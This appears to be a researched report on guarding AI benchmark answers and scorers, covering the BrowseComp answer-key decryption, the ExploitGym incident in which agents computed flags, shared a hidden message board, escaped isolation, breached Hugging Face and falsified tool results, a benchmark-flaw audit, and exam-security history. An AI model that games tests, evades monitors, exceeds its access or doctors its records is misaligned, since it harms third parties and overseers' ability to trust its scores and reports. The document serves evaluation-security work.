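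The model considered whether the question might be deliberately unanswerable, to test whether an AI would admit defeat. It then went through the benchmarks it could name. It ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and eventually sent subagents to find BrowseComp and how to decrypt it. They found the decryption method and password in public code, and the model wrote its own program to apply them. Its web tool couldn't read the format of the official file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

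In one of the two cases, the model checked the decrypted answer with an ordinary web search before submitting it, and in the other it submitted the answer directly. Anthropic believes this is the first documented case of a model working out which test it was in, without being told, and then solving the test itself. The company doesn't treat it as an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search.

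One of these runs used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026). If this was the run with the 30-million-token search, the model used about three quarters of its tokens working honestly before it tried another approach. A tighter token limit would probably have prevented this decryption, but it would also have lowered honest scores, because Anthropic found that higher limits substantially improve performance on the hardest questions.

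Decryption was less common than ordinary leaks. Anthropic flagged 11 solutions in the multi-agent setup, and Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis* divides them into nine ordinary leaks and the two decryptions. The single-agent setup had three flagged solutions.

| Setup | Flagged solutions | Share of 1,266 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents | 11 | 0.87% |
| One agent | 3 | 0.24% |

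These percentages cover every flagged solution, though some reports treat them as the rates at which the model hacked the test. The two decryptions alone come to 0.16%. The 3.7-fold difference between the setups may also be due to chance. If the true rates were equal, 14 cases would split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. It is still plausible that several agents find more leaks, because they open more pages.

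The model tried the same strategy on 16 other questions and failed. In four cases, it stopped looking for the answer and searched only for the benchmark, and it never gave a usable answer. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees a reproducible pattern in the 18 runs and wants researchers to treat test integrity as a continuing contest with an adversary.

### Whether it was encryption at all

The flyingpenguin security blog post *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* objects to the word "decrypted". BrowseComp's scheme combines each answer with a repeating key, and repeating the operation restores the text. The key comes from a password, the benchmark's canary string, which is in the same public file as the scrambled answers. The model therefore applied a short published procedure with a published password rather than breaking a cipher, and the post argues that such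 a scheme should be called obfuscation.

The post's criticism of the scheme is correct, and Jacovi and colleagues had acknowledged the same limitation. But the post overstates its case when it calls Anthropic's account disinformation. The surprising part was that a model given only a question identified which of many benchmarks it came from and then chose to look for the answer key. Any later agent that gets this far will easily unscramble the answers.

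The post is more useful on what stopped the model. Sign-in pages blocked six attempts and unreadable file types blocked three. flyingpenguin counts both as real controls, but the file types were an obstacle only because the web tool happened to be unable to read them, and the model got around this by finding another copy. Sign-in pages work better if every copy is behind one, which is hard to arrange. Several successors to BrowseComp, including BrowseComp-Plus, use the same scheme and publish their own decryption scripts.

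Angulo and colleagues point out that no remedy designed for training data stops an agent from acquiring answers during a run. Scrambling answers with a published key is still worth doing, since it takes almost no effort and keeps them out of crawled text and ordinary search results. This protects against an agent that would otherwise find an answer by accident, but gives very little protection against one that has identified the test.

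### Hashed answers

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing the passwords themselves. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) applied the idea to benchmarks on dangerous subjects such as bioterrorism, where a published answer key would serve as a manual.

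In Bricman's protocol, experts write questions and hash their answers. An auditor then sends each expert the other experts' questions and receives hashed answers. The auditor keeps only the questions that enough experts answered and whose hashed answers agree, and publishes them with the hashes. A developer can hash a model's answer and check whether it matches the published hash. Unlike BrowseComp's scheme, this protocol has no password that an agent could find, and even the auditor never sees the answers in readable form.

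An agent can still guess a hashed answer. If the answer is a whole number between 0 and 999, the agent can hash all 1,000 possibilities and look for the match. With an ordinary fast hash, this takes a small fraction of a second. If each check takes a second, it takes at most about 17 minutes, and half that on average.

For comparison, a string of 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, has 16^32 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. Trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10^19 years.

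| Type of answer | Possibilities | Time to try all, at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 4 | 4 seconds |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| Date in a known century | About 36,500 | 10 hours |
| Name on a list of a million | 1,000,000 | 12 days |
| 32 random characters, as above | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^31 years |

Testers can slow down guessing by using a deliberately slow hash. Bricman describes settings at which one hash takes about a minute on one core of a consumer processor, so 1,000 guesses take about 17 hours. An attacker with 100 cores would need only about 10 minutes, although the hash's heavy memory use makes it harder to run many guesses at once. The slow hash also delays honest testers, who need about 17 hours to score 1,000 answers on one core.

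The table assumes that an attacker guesses blindly, but a language model can start with the most likely answers. If the right name is among the model's best 100 candidates, a list of a million names gives no real protection, and the model can find the answer in under two hours even with the slow hash. Bricman replies that a model that needs so few guesses already has part of the knowledge. That is a fair point when the concern is dangerous knowledge, but it is less helpful for benchmarks. A benchmark score is supposed to measure how often the model's submitted answer is right, and a public hash lets an agent test as many answers as it likes before submitting one.

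Hashing BrowseComp's answers would have stopped the model from reading all 1,266 at once. But an agent that had narrowed a question down to 20 people could have hashed the 20 names and submitted the one whose hash matched.

Hashes also require an exact match. A scorer with only a hash can't match "J. S. Bach" to "Johann Sebastian Bach". Bricman therefore wants answers that are obscure yet unambiguous, such as the standard name of a chemical. Hashing doesn't work for proofs and essays, because two correct ones can be worded differently, or for hidden tests in coding tasks, because the scorer has to run them.

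Hashing therefore works well only for answers that are long random strings, as the flags in security tasks can be. If the scorer stores only the hash of a random flag, an agent that reads the hash can't recover the flag. Flags that spell out a phrase are less secure, because models can guess them from the wording of the challenge, as models did in CAISI's tests, and a public hash would let them check unlimited guesses. Hashing also doesn't protect copies of the flag outside the scorer, such as those on the practice system or in a published walkthrough.

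### Withholding the key and committing to it in advance

Encrypted answers are safe in public if the key is strong and stays secret. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten research-level mathematics questions that they had solved but never published. They put encrypted answers online, then released readable ones on February 13, about a week after the questions. Until then, models could use the internet freely because there was no solution to find. Nobody could reuse the questions afterwards. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the first round as an informal, ungraded experiment that informed the design of a more formal benchmark.

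Posting answers in advance also helps to show that the testers didn't change them after seeing the results. Cryptographers have a tool for this called a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the content, and binding, so that the person who made it can't later pass off different content as the original. Encryption alone isn't always binding, since with some ciphers a different key can turn the same file into a different message.

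A tester can make a commitment with a hash:

commitment = hash(random string, answer key)

The tester publishes the commitment before the test and reveals the random string and the answer key afterwards. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with the commitment. The commitment is binding because finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible (*Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation*, 2025).

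If the random string, called a salt, is long and secret, even an answer between 0 and 999 is safe, because a guesser would have to guess the salt as well. Bricman's protocol uses the question as the salt, and the question is public so that outsiders can check answers. This public salt prevents an attacker from preparing one table of hashes for many questions, but it doesn't slow down an attack on a single question. A tester can protect short answers with a secret salt, but then nobody else can score a model until the tester reveals it.

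*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) contains sealed commitments to ranked lists of predictions, dated by a public timestamp in the Bitcoin blockchain. In some of the lists, each position has its own 16-byte random salt, so its entry can be revealed separately. A benchmark's designers could use the same method to reveal the answer to one disputed item while keeping the others sealed.

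The commitment can also cover the test files, the prompts and the grading code, all of which *Know2Guess* (2026) hashed before scoring any model on the test set. It accepted only results whose dataset hash matched. Publishing the hash beforehand also guards against an intruder who alters the reference answers, since the altered file would no longer match.

Verification should also check when the secret is revealed. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026), the exam questions depended on a committed secret and a public random number generated later. A step run by mistake logged the secret nine seconds before the random number came out. This did no harm because the log was private and computing the questions required both values. But the verification program didn't check the timing, so it would have passed a run in which the secret was revealed too early.

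A commitment also can't show that the answers are right. Benchmarks often contain errors, and a tester who finds one after committing should fix it. *Sealed bets* has a sensible rule that withdrawn versions stay on the public record and a later entry declares each withdrawal. A tester who followed it could correct a wrong answer but couldn't hide the correction.

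## Keeping the scorer and its secrets out of the agent's reach

An agent can't guess a long random flag, but the flag has to be in readable form on some machine during the test, and a scorer has to check what the agent submits. An agent with good computer skills may be able to reach both the flag and the scorer. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test worked out their own flags, escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and outside investigators have since published detailed accounts, which show that much of the trouble came from ordinary choices in the test's design.

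### The ExploitGym test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks built from real security flaws in everyday programs, Google's V8 browser engine and the core of the Linux operating system. Each agent gets the flawed software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026, *ExploitGym*). The agent has to turn these into an attack that runs code without permission. A separate target machine holds a flag, which the agent should be able to read only if its attack works.

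To pass, an agent must capture the flag by exploiting the intended flaw, and a second AI agent reads the transcript to judge whether it did. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but had only 120 successes, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and had 157. Counting flags alone would have raised their scores by 75% and 44%. Many of the rejected runs still showed skill, since the agent had found and exploited a different flaw.

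Working attacks are so hard to write that ExploitGym's designers don't have one for every task. They point out that this limits contamination, because few complete solutions exist to leak. But a reference solution is also the usual proof that a task is solvable, and some ExploitGym tasks turned out to be unsolvable.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI ran the test on tens of thousands of agents at once, without the safeguards it applies to its public products. Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they shared a store of software packages and found a way to leave messages in it.

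Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining this message board and about 1,300 transcripts. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

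The agents reached the internet through flaws in the package store, found login credentials that people had accidentally made public, and exploited further flaws to get into Hugging Face's private systems. Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity from an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff let the run continue |
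| July 4 to 6 | Agents' activity brings down the package store, and OpenAI discovers that they had taken control of it and rebuilds it |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its security tests |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to an ExploitGym run |
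| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and stops the runs |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after its agents first got data out of Hugging Face's servers, and a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI accepts that some of these could have prompted an earlier response. It says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

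### What the agents were after

The first accounts described a theft of answers. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote the day after the disclosure that the model had broken into Hugging Face to cheat "by stealing the answers". OpenAI's later report similarly says that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. They had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the peak hour for recruitment. The model identified interest in the scorer in 97 of them and interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When made to pick one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

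Those percentages are weak evidence, because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for their analysis. The order of events is stronger evidence for their conclusion. By the time of the attack, the agents on the board already knew how to produce their flags, and many had decided that their tasks had no solution to steal.

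OpenAI's account is still partly right. The search for credentials began when an agent was trying to get a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. Agents later downloaded private CyberGym files from Hugging Face. The two accounts probably describe a mixture of motives that varied between agents and often overlapped within a single agent.

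The difference matters when protecting a test because removing every solution from Hugging Face would probably not have prevented the attack. Agents can also seek out grading code, old transcripts and anything else that might reveal how the scorer works.

### Why agents with the flags kept looking

ExploitGym's software computes each flag from a secret and some details of the task:

flag = keyed hash(secret, task details)

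Nobody can predict a flag without the secret, but OpenAI's runs used the default secret, so an agent that knew the formula could compute its flag without attacking anything. One agent suggested this within an hour of the board's first message, and another later confirmed it by comparing a computed flag with one it had extracted from its target. The benchmark's paper accurately describes the flags as "dynamically generated", but a newly generated flag is still predictable if the secret behind it is public.

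The agents then did not submit these flags. Their instructions said that they would fail if they used anything except the intended flaw, and they had read in the paper about the judge that checks transcripts. But OpenAI had not included the judge in its version of the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the computed flags. Instead, the agents spent days trying to fool the missing judge, and that work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

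Some agents believed that merely seeing a computed flag had ruined their chances, because the judge would find it in the transcript, so they looked for ways to erase the evidence. If they had known there was no judge, they might have submitted the flags and left Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI would have had a badly inflated score instead.

Many agents on the board also had tasks that were impossible by mistake. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI says no model has ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. OpenAI's figure is probably the lower of the two because a scorer without the judge also accepts flags that agents obtained through other flaws.

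Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. This may be partly because agents stuck on hard tasks had more time to find the board, since OpenAI found that participation could rise with the amount of reasoning as well as with difficulty.

Broken tasks had caused trouble at OpenAI before. In May, during training, an agent needed a file missing from its environment, so it left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into an earlier message board.

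The AISI case mentioned earlier shows that this can happen with a single model. A misconfigured task led the model to try to get into AISI's own systems, and the attempt set off an alarm. OpenAI's tools had also raised an alarm in June, but the staff who investigated it decided they didn't need to stop the run.

### Flaws that expose keys and scorers

Other benchmarks have similar weaknesses. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an AI auditor built at the University of California, Berkeley. BenchJack reads a benchmark's code, looks for eight kinds of flaw and then tries to get the highest score without solving any tasks. It found 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them.

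Four of the eight kinds put the key, the scorer or the result within the agent's reach. Every benchmark in the audit had at least one of them as a main flaw:

| Flaw | Benchmarks where it was a main flaw |
|---|---|
| The agent and the scorer share an environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| The answers come with the test | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| The scorer runs material that the agent controls | NetArena, AgentBench |
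| The scorer trusts output that the agent can alter | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |

A fifth kind, excessive permissions, makes the others easier to exploit. The remaining three concern the scoring, such as a rule that accepts any answer containing the right keywords.

The audit measures what a determined attacker with the benchmark's code could do, not how often agents cheat in practice. But the code of many benchmarks is public, and the ExploitGym agents had studied how their test worked.

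Wang, Li and colleagues also had a second agent repair the flaws. Nearly all the original attacks then failed, but when BenchJack looked for new ones, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of repair and attack, its success rate was below 10% on those four and zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable after their repairs.

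The researchers conclude that some flaws are design choices that a patch can't fix, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process. This seems right, although SWE-bench Pro improved even though a shared environment was one of its main flaws. A rate of zero means only that this auditor found no further attack, and a more capable auditor might find one.

### Building a safer arrangement

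The easiest improvement is to use a new random secret for every run. When a run starts, the harness generates a long random string, puts it on the target as the flag and gives the scorer a copy. Agents can't compute this flag from public information, and one agent's flag is useless to another, even on the same task. In July this would have stopped agents from computing their flags. It probably wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents had already decided that they couldn't use the flags they had computed.

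Random secrets require little more than recording one flag per run. A tester can also compute all flags from one long master secret, but then leaking that secret exposes every flag. A harness that uses a master secret should not start while the secret still has its default value. Neither method works for questions with a fixed answer, such as the date of a battle.

The scorer's copy of the key should be on a machine that the agent can't reach. This protects against agents that search their own disks, like the ones that found a Cybench flag in a configuration file. It would have made no difference to the computed flags, because the agents didn't need to steal them.

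Separation also depends on the connection between the two machines. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It used a flaw in the setup to access the library and copied it into its submission. The scorer accepted the copy, so training rewarded the agent for copying. The connection should therefore carry as little as possible, ideally just the submission.

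Keeping the scorer and its secrets out of reach is harder for coding tasks, because the scorer has to run the agent's program. A tester could run the program on a disposable machine that receives only the test inputs, then compare its outputs with the correct ones on another machine. This requires more machines and slows scoring, and the program can still see the inputs.

Runs also should not share services. Without the package store, the agents would have had no easy way to communicate, and the one that found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 would have had trouble passing them to hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that no single agent could have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest.

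Emptying a shared service between runs isn't enough. OpenAI's rebuild on July 6 erased the old messages, but agents had a new message board two days later. On July 19, agents using a different internal model found secrets that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access. Giving each run its own store and deleting it afterwards would prevent both problems.

However, tens of thousands of separate stores would be expensive. Installing the necessary packages in advance and providing no store is cheaper, but then an agent can't get a tool that the tester didn't foresee. OpenAI has removed the store from its research environment. Even with separate stores, a single agent could have used a flaw in its own store to reach the internet, so the tester would still need the network isolation described earlier.

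Scoring should begin only after the agent and every program it started have stopped. Some ExploitGym agents left scripts running that reported to the board when the scorer started, and one report revealed the beginning of the scorer's command. A tester can prevent this by copying the submission to a clean machine and shutting down the old one before scoring. When the submission is a flag, the scorer only has to compare two strings, so it never needs to run in the agent's environment.

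This would have kept the agents from seeing the scorer, though not from accessing the board or the internet. But it delays results, and some honest work is hard to move. For example, if the task is to get a server running, copying the server to another machine may break it.

A check on how the agent got its result would have rejected the computed flags. Wang, Schiller and colleagues tested two AI judges against human experts on 58 runs. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58. The other agreed on 56 and wrongly passed two attacks that had used unrelated flaws. On 313 further results, the judges agreed with each other on 294, which left 19, or 6%, for people to decide. The check therefore mainly requires two AI judgements for each captured flag and a modest amount of expert time.

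These figures show that judges can tell one flaw from another, but not that they can detect a faked record. The ExploitGym agents expected a judge to read their records, which gave them a strong incentive to fake them. That incentive is the main drawback of a check, and OpenAI's runs had it without the check's benefit.

It is unclear which records the agents managed to falsify. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in at least 96 (about 7%) of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors use different records from the ones the investigators received. The falsifications were small tests, and the agents' preparations for them remained visible, so a judge that reads the whole transcript might notice them. Recording the agent's actions on a system the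 agent can't alter would be safer.

All these steps make cheating harder, but an agent with an impossible task still can't pass honestly. A tester could drop the tasks that nobody has solved, which would have removed nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the board. But some of the 198 may just be very hard, and those would be the most useful for measuring the next model. One compromise is to score them separately and give agents less time on them.

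ExploitGym's scoring also favours persistence. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged a flaw impossible to exploit. When they were right, they scored zero, the same as an agent that kept trying. Testers could give agents credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, but they would first have to know which tasks are impossible.

Finally, testers should treat any outside site that might hold answers, transcripts or grading code as a possible target of their agents, even if the site has no formal part in the test. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. A company that expected its agents to attack such sites would have checked its own runs first. The attack was already over, so checking then would only have brought the disclosure forward by a few days. Treating the June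 alert as a sign of danger to others might have prevented the attack.

Instructions can reduce the risk but not remove it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the harness and system prompt from its public products could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. If the number of attackers in July had fallen by the same factor, about seven would have remained, and it took only one to find the credentials and post them for the rest.

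OpenAI now bars high-risk runs from any direct or indirect internet connection, apart from a cached service for specific purposes. It is also adding separate layers of network control so that a single failure doesn't give an agent access to the internet. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI expects the tighter security to slow its research.

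## How examination bodies guard live questions

An exam question is live while it counts towards candidates' scores. Many examination bodies keep live questions secret for months or years, although authors, reviewers, test-centre staff and thousands of candidates have to see them. The bodies limit who sees a question at each stage of its development and use, and prepare for the leaks that happen anyway.

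The main American code of practice is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the professional bodies AERA, APA and NCME. Its 1999 edition, as quoted in Sacramento State's *Test Security*, calls for reasonable efforts to remove opportunities for fraud and makes test users responsible for protecting materials "at all times". The International Test Commission and Association of Test Publishers' *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment* (2022) are more practical. The *TILSA Test Security Guidebook* (2013) covers state school tests in the US. Croft's *A Review of State Test Security Laws in 2013* (2014) notes that the guidebook, like two similar reports, treats prevention as the most important part of security, because good prevention leaves less to detect and investigate.

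### From author to retirement

1. Writing. Authors draft the question, and reviewers, editors and translators check it. The 2022 guidelines recommend that all of them sign confidentiality agreements, see only the material they need, and lose access when they finish.
2. Trial. Candidates answer the question in a real exam, but it doesn't affect their scores. The testing body learns how hard it is and whether it works. Croft points out that a question that leaks during its trial has to be replaced just like one that leaks later, so it needs protection from the start.
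3. Storage and delivery. For paper tests, the Florida Department of Education requires a chain-of-custody form and a locked storage room that no more than three people can enter. For computer tests, the 2022 guidelines call for strong encryption of any questions stored at the test site.
4. The sitting. Candidates see the question under supervision, after staff have checked their identity, preferably with more than one document. The software can block other programs, and the seating can keep candidates from seeing one another's screens.
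5. Reuse, release or retirement. The testing body returns the question to its secret stock, publishes it or stops using it. The National Registry of EMTs' *Examination Development Security*, a policy for the certification of American ambulance staff, counts a question as operational only between the end of its trial and its permanent retirement.

### How questions get out

The 2022 guidelines define a threat's risk as its likelihood multiplied by the harm it would do, so the most serious threats differ from one exam to another.

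Thieves can open paper booklets on the way to a test centre or copy the files of a computer test. Staff can tell from a broken seal that a booklet has been opened, but a file looks the same after someone copies it.

Insiders can cheat using access they already have. In Atlanta, 82 educators in 30 schools confessed to improperly raising scores on state tests from 2008–09, according to *K-12 Education* (2013), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO surveyed every state and the District of Columbia, and 40 of them had received allegations of cheating by school officials over two school years. Of the 51 surveyed, 33 had confirmed at least one case. School staff often had a stake in the results, since 24 states used test scores to evaluate educators.

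Candidates can also memorise questions and reproduce them later. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Ass'n of Am. Med. Colls. v. Mikaelian* describes a 1983 case about the American medical school admission test, which reused up to half of its questions. The owner of a coaching company had taken the test eight times, and the dispute concerned 879 questions in the company's practice material.

Recalled questions spread much further online, where websites known as brain dumps collect them. They can also spread by email. In 2013 a federal court in Texas ruled that a defendant had infringed copyright by emailing questions from past radiology exams to members of a study service (Willamette Law Online, *Am. Registry of Radiologic Technologists v. Bennett*, 2013).

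### The 1994 GRE case

The best-documented case of pooled memory concerns the GRE, an American admission test for graduate schools. In November 1993 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the non-profit that runs it, introduced a computer-adaptive version, which chose each question based on the candidate's previous answers. In theory, no two candidates would get the same exam, so ETS offered it almost every day of the year. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the paper version ran four times a year with new questions each time.

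The theory works only if the stock of questions is large enough. ETS assured a New York State Senate committee in May 1994 that it used many pools of questions at once. But according to Judge Motz's 1997 opinion in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*, it used one pool from November 1993 until the start of October 1994, then replaced it with a second. *ETS and Test Cheating*, an account of the court papers by the advocacy group FairTest, quotes ETS test developers who warned a year before the launch that a group might memorise parts of the pool and combine them.

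Kaplan, a large test-preparation company, did this with the GRE. Jose Ferreira, who managed its GRE courses, took the test in the summer of 1994 and sent three other employees to take it. Three more took it between October 28 and November 15, after ETS had changed the pool, and remembered many of the same questions. Kaplan's chief executive then approved a larger effort, and 15 more employees took the test around the country. Ferreira compiled about 200 live questions from their recollections. Only 18 Kaplan employees had seen the new pool by then, so an average of about 11 different questions per person was enough to produce the list.

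ETS received the list on December 10 and thanked Kaplan at a meeting two days later. ETS's president allegedly suggested that the questions were old, so Kaplan sent two more employees, who saw the same questions. ETS suspended the test for the last week of December and offered it for only two or three weeks a month until August 1995. It began rotating question pools and writing new ones faster. It also studied how much the questions overlapped between candidates, how easily people could memorise them and how much knowing them in advance raised scores. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reports that ETS also delayed its plan to move the whole GRE to computers.

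Kaplan and ETS disagreed about how serious the weakness was. A Kaplan spokeswoman said in Deseret News' *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (1994) that any student could help a friend by remembering a few questions. Motz thought a jury might find that Kaplan had exaggerated, since its own effort was large and highly organised. But ETS's president later conceded under oath that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage. This is strong evidence for Kaplan's view, because the admission did not help ETS in its own lawsuit.

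ETS had sued Kaplan within weeks of thanking it. In 1997 Motz dismissed every claim except copyright infringement. The contract and fraud claims failed because ETS had asked for no damages. Motz also doubted that the confidentiality statement was binding, because candidates saw it only on the day of the test, when it was too late to get a refund. The claim under a law against unauthorised access to stored communications failed because Motz read the law as not covering people who misuse material they were allowed to see.

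On copyright, Motz wrote that Kaplan would have done nothing wrong if it had simply told ETS about the problem. But Kaplan had also hired a public relations firm, written to the deans of some 80 universities and colleges and advertised its research abilities, and a jury could decide that this made the copying unfair. Before any jury decided the question, Kaplan agreed in January 1998 to pay $150,000 and to stop memorising and reproducing ETS questions (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*). Kaplan did not admit to breaking the law.

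### Reusing questions or publishing them

ETS could have avoided the problem by never using a question twice, but writing questions is slow and expensive. "We don't have an infinite supply of questions," its president told the Los Angeles Times. The paper GRE needed four sets of questions a year, while a test that ran on 300 days a year and published each day's questions would have needed 300. Reusing some questions, as the German medical entrance test does, also makes an exam easier to compare with last year's.

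A testing body that reuses questions has to pay for security and for investigations when security fails. Croft reports that the District of Columbia spent more than $250,000 on outside investigators in 2012. A single leak can also spoil a large part of the body's stock of questions.

Secrecy can also be unfair, because candidates who know someone with a good memory, or can pay a coaching firm that employs such a person, may see questions that others can't. FairTest reports that New York extended some of its disclosure rules to adaptive tests partly to give everyone the same access to old questions. Earlier, in 1990, a judge had permanently barred the state from enforcing its disclosure law against the Association of American Medical Colleges, because federal copyright law expressly covers secure tests (Education Week, 1990).

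Outsiders also find faults that testing bodies miss. In October 1993 ETS tried a new type of question on the GRE, and Ferreira worked out how to answer it without the problem-solving skills it was supposed to measure. Kaplan explained the trick to ETS, which withdrew the questions. If outsiders can't study the questions, such a shortcut may remain for years.

An exam body can safely publish a question if it never counts that question again. But the designers of many AI benchmarks publish the questions and answers, and testers keep using them. *First Proof* followed the exam rule with its ten mathematics questions.

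Publishing questions after one use should be easier for agent tests than for the GRE. A tester can run all the current models on one set of questions within a few days, much as candidates sit a paper exam together. When a new model appears, the tester can compare it with the old models by running them all on a new set, which an examination body can't do with last year's candidates. This requires the old models to remain available, and running agents on long tasks is expensive.

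### What carries over to agent tests

Supervision works in an exam hall because a few people can watch candidates who work slowly and can't tamper with the room. It works less well at a distance. ETS says it cancelled over 200% more scores on the GRE and TOEFL, its English test, in the second year of home testing than in the first. This is weak evidence about cheating, since the figure doesn't account for any growth in the number of home tests or for better detection. A tester running tens of thousands of agents is in a worse position than someone watching candidates through webcams, because software has to do most of the watching and the agents may be able to interfere with it.

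Identity checks keep an expert from sitting an exam in someone else's place and help testing bodies notice people who retake it repeatedly. When testing an AI agent, the tester needs to know exactly which model, harness and settings produced a score. A limit on sittings per candidate has no obvious equivalent for agents, because one model can run as a thousand copies at once.

Legal threats work on people and companies with something to lose. Courts in other countries have also ruled for test owners. *Chinese Court Rules To Protect TOEFL, GRE And GMAT Copyrights* (Meland, 2005) reports that a Chinese court ordered a Beijing school to pay damages for infringing the copyright of three American tests. An agent can't pay damages, but the law can still restrain the company that runs it and the people who repost benchmark questions. Motz's doubts about ETS's confidentiality statement suggest that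 test owners should get people to accept the conditions before giving them access, as dataset sites do with access forms.

The 2022 guidelines also recommend telling candidates that the testing body looks for cheating and will probably catch those who cheat. This advice could backfire with agents. The ExploitGym agents held back their computed flags because they expected a judge, but they also tried to fool it. A human candidate who expects to be caught will more often decide not to cheat.

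Agents are easier to guard against than people in one respect, because a model normally keeps nothing from a run once it ends, while human candidates remember the questions. Kaplan's method works for agents only if something outside the model preserves the questions, such as a shared service where agents leave notes, or transcripts that later become training data. Testers can delete these notes and transcripts or restrict access to them.

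The precautions that examination bodies apply to their own staff carry over best to AI evaluations, because they don't depend on how the test taker thinks. One such precaution is limiting access to those who need it, which applies to programs as well as people. For example, a tester can remove the reference solution from the agent's environment once the authors have finished checking the task.

Access logs are the digital counterpart of Florida's chain-of-custody form. A test owner can record every person and program that opens the answer key, which helps narrow down the source of a leak. Like the record of an agent's actions, the log has to be stored where the agent can't change it.

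Someone also has to act on what a record shows. The International Test Commission and Association of Test Publishers warn that "detection without response is typically ineffective" and recommend a written plan that assigns responsibilities in advance. If OpenAI had had a plan listing which findings automatically stop a run, the on-call staff who handled the June alert would have had to rely less on their own judgement.

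Examination bodies search the web for leaked questions, ask sites to take them down and try to build lasting relationships with the site owners. Benchmark owners can do the same, which would help with leaks such as the open copies of Humanity's Last Exam on Hugging Face. This won't remove everything, because benchmark owners have no right to take down walkthroughs and bug fixes that other people wrote.

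Retiring questions on a schedule limits the damage from leaks that nobody can take down. ETS had a second pool of questions ready in October 1994 but used the first for 11 months, then relied on the second alone until Kaplan exposed it. A benchmark owner can avoid this by setting each item's retirement date in advance and keeping replacements ready for any that leak before then.

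## Private test sets and who holds them

A benchmark owner who keeps some items private has to decide which parts of the test to publish and whom to trust with the rest. Keeping items private works well against an agent that searches the web, because a search can't return an item nobody has posted. But the model still has to receive the item during the test, and for most leading models that means sending it to the company that made them.

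### Ways to divide a test

Most test owners publish some items so that developers can practise and see the format. They keep the rest private and count only the scores on those.

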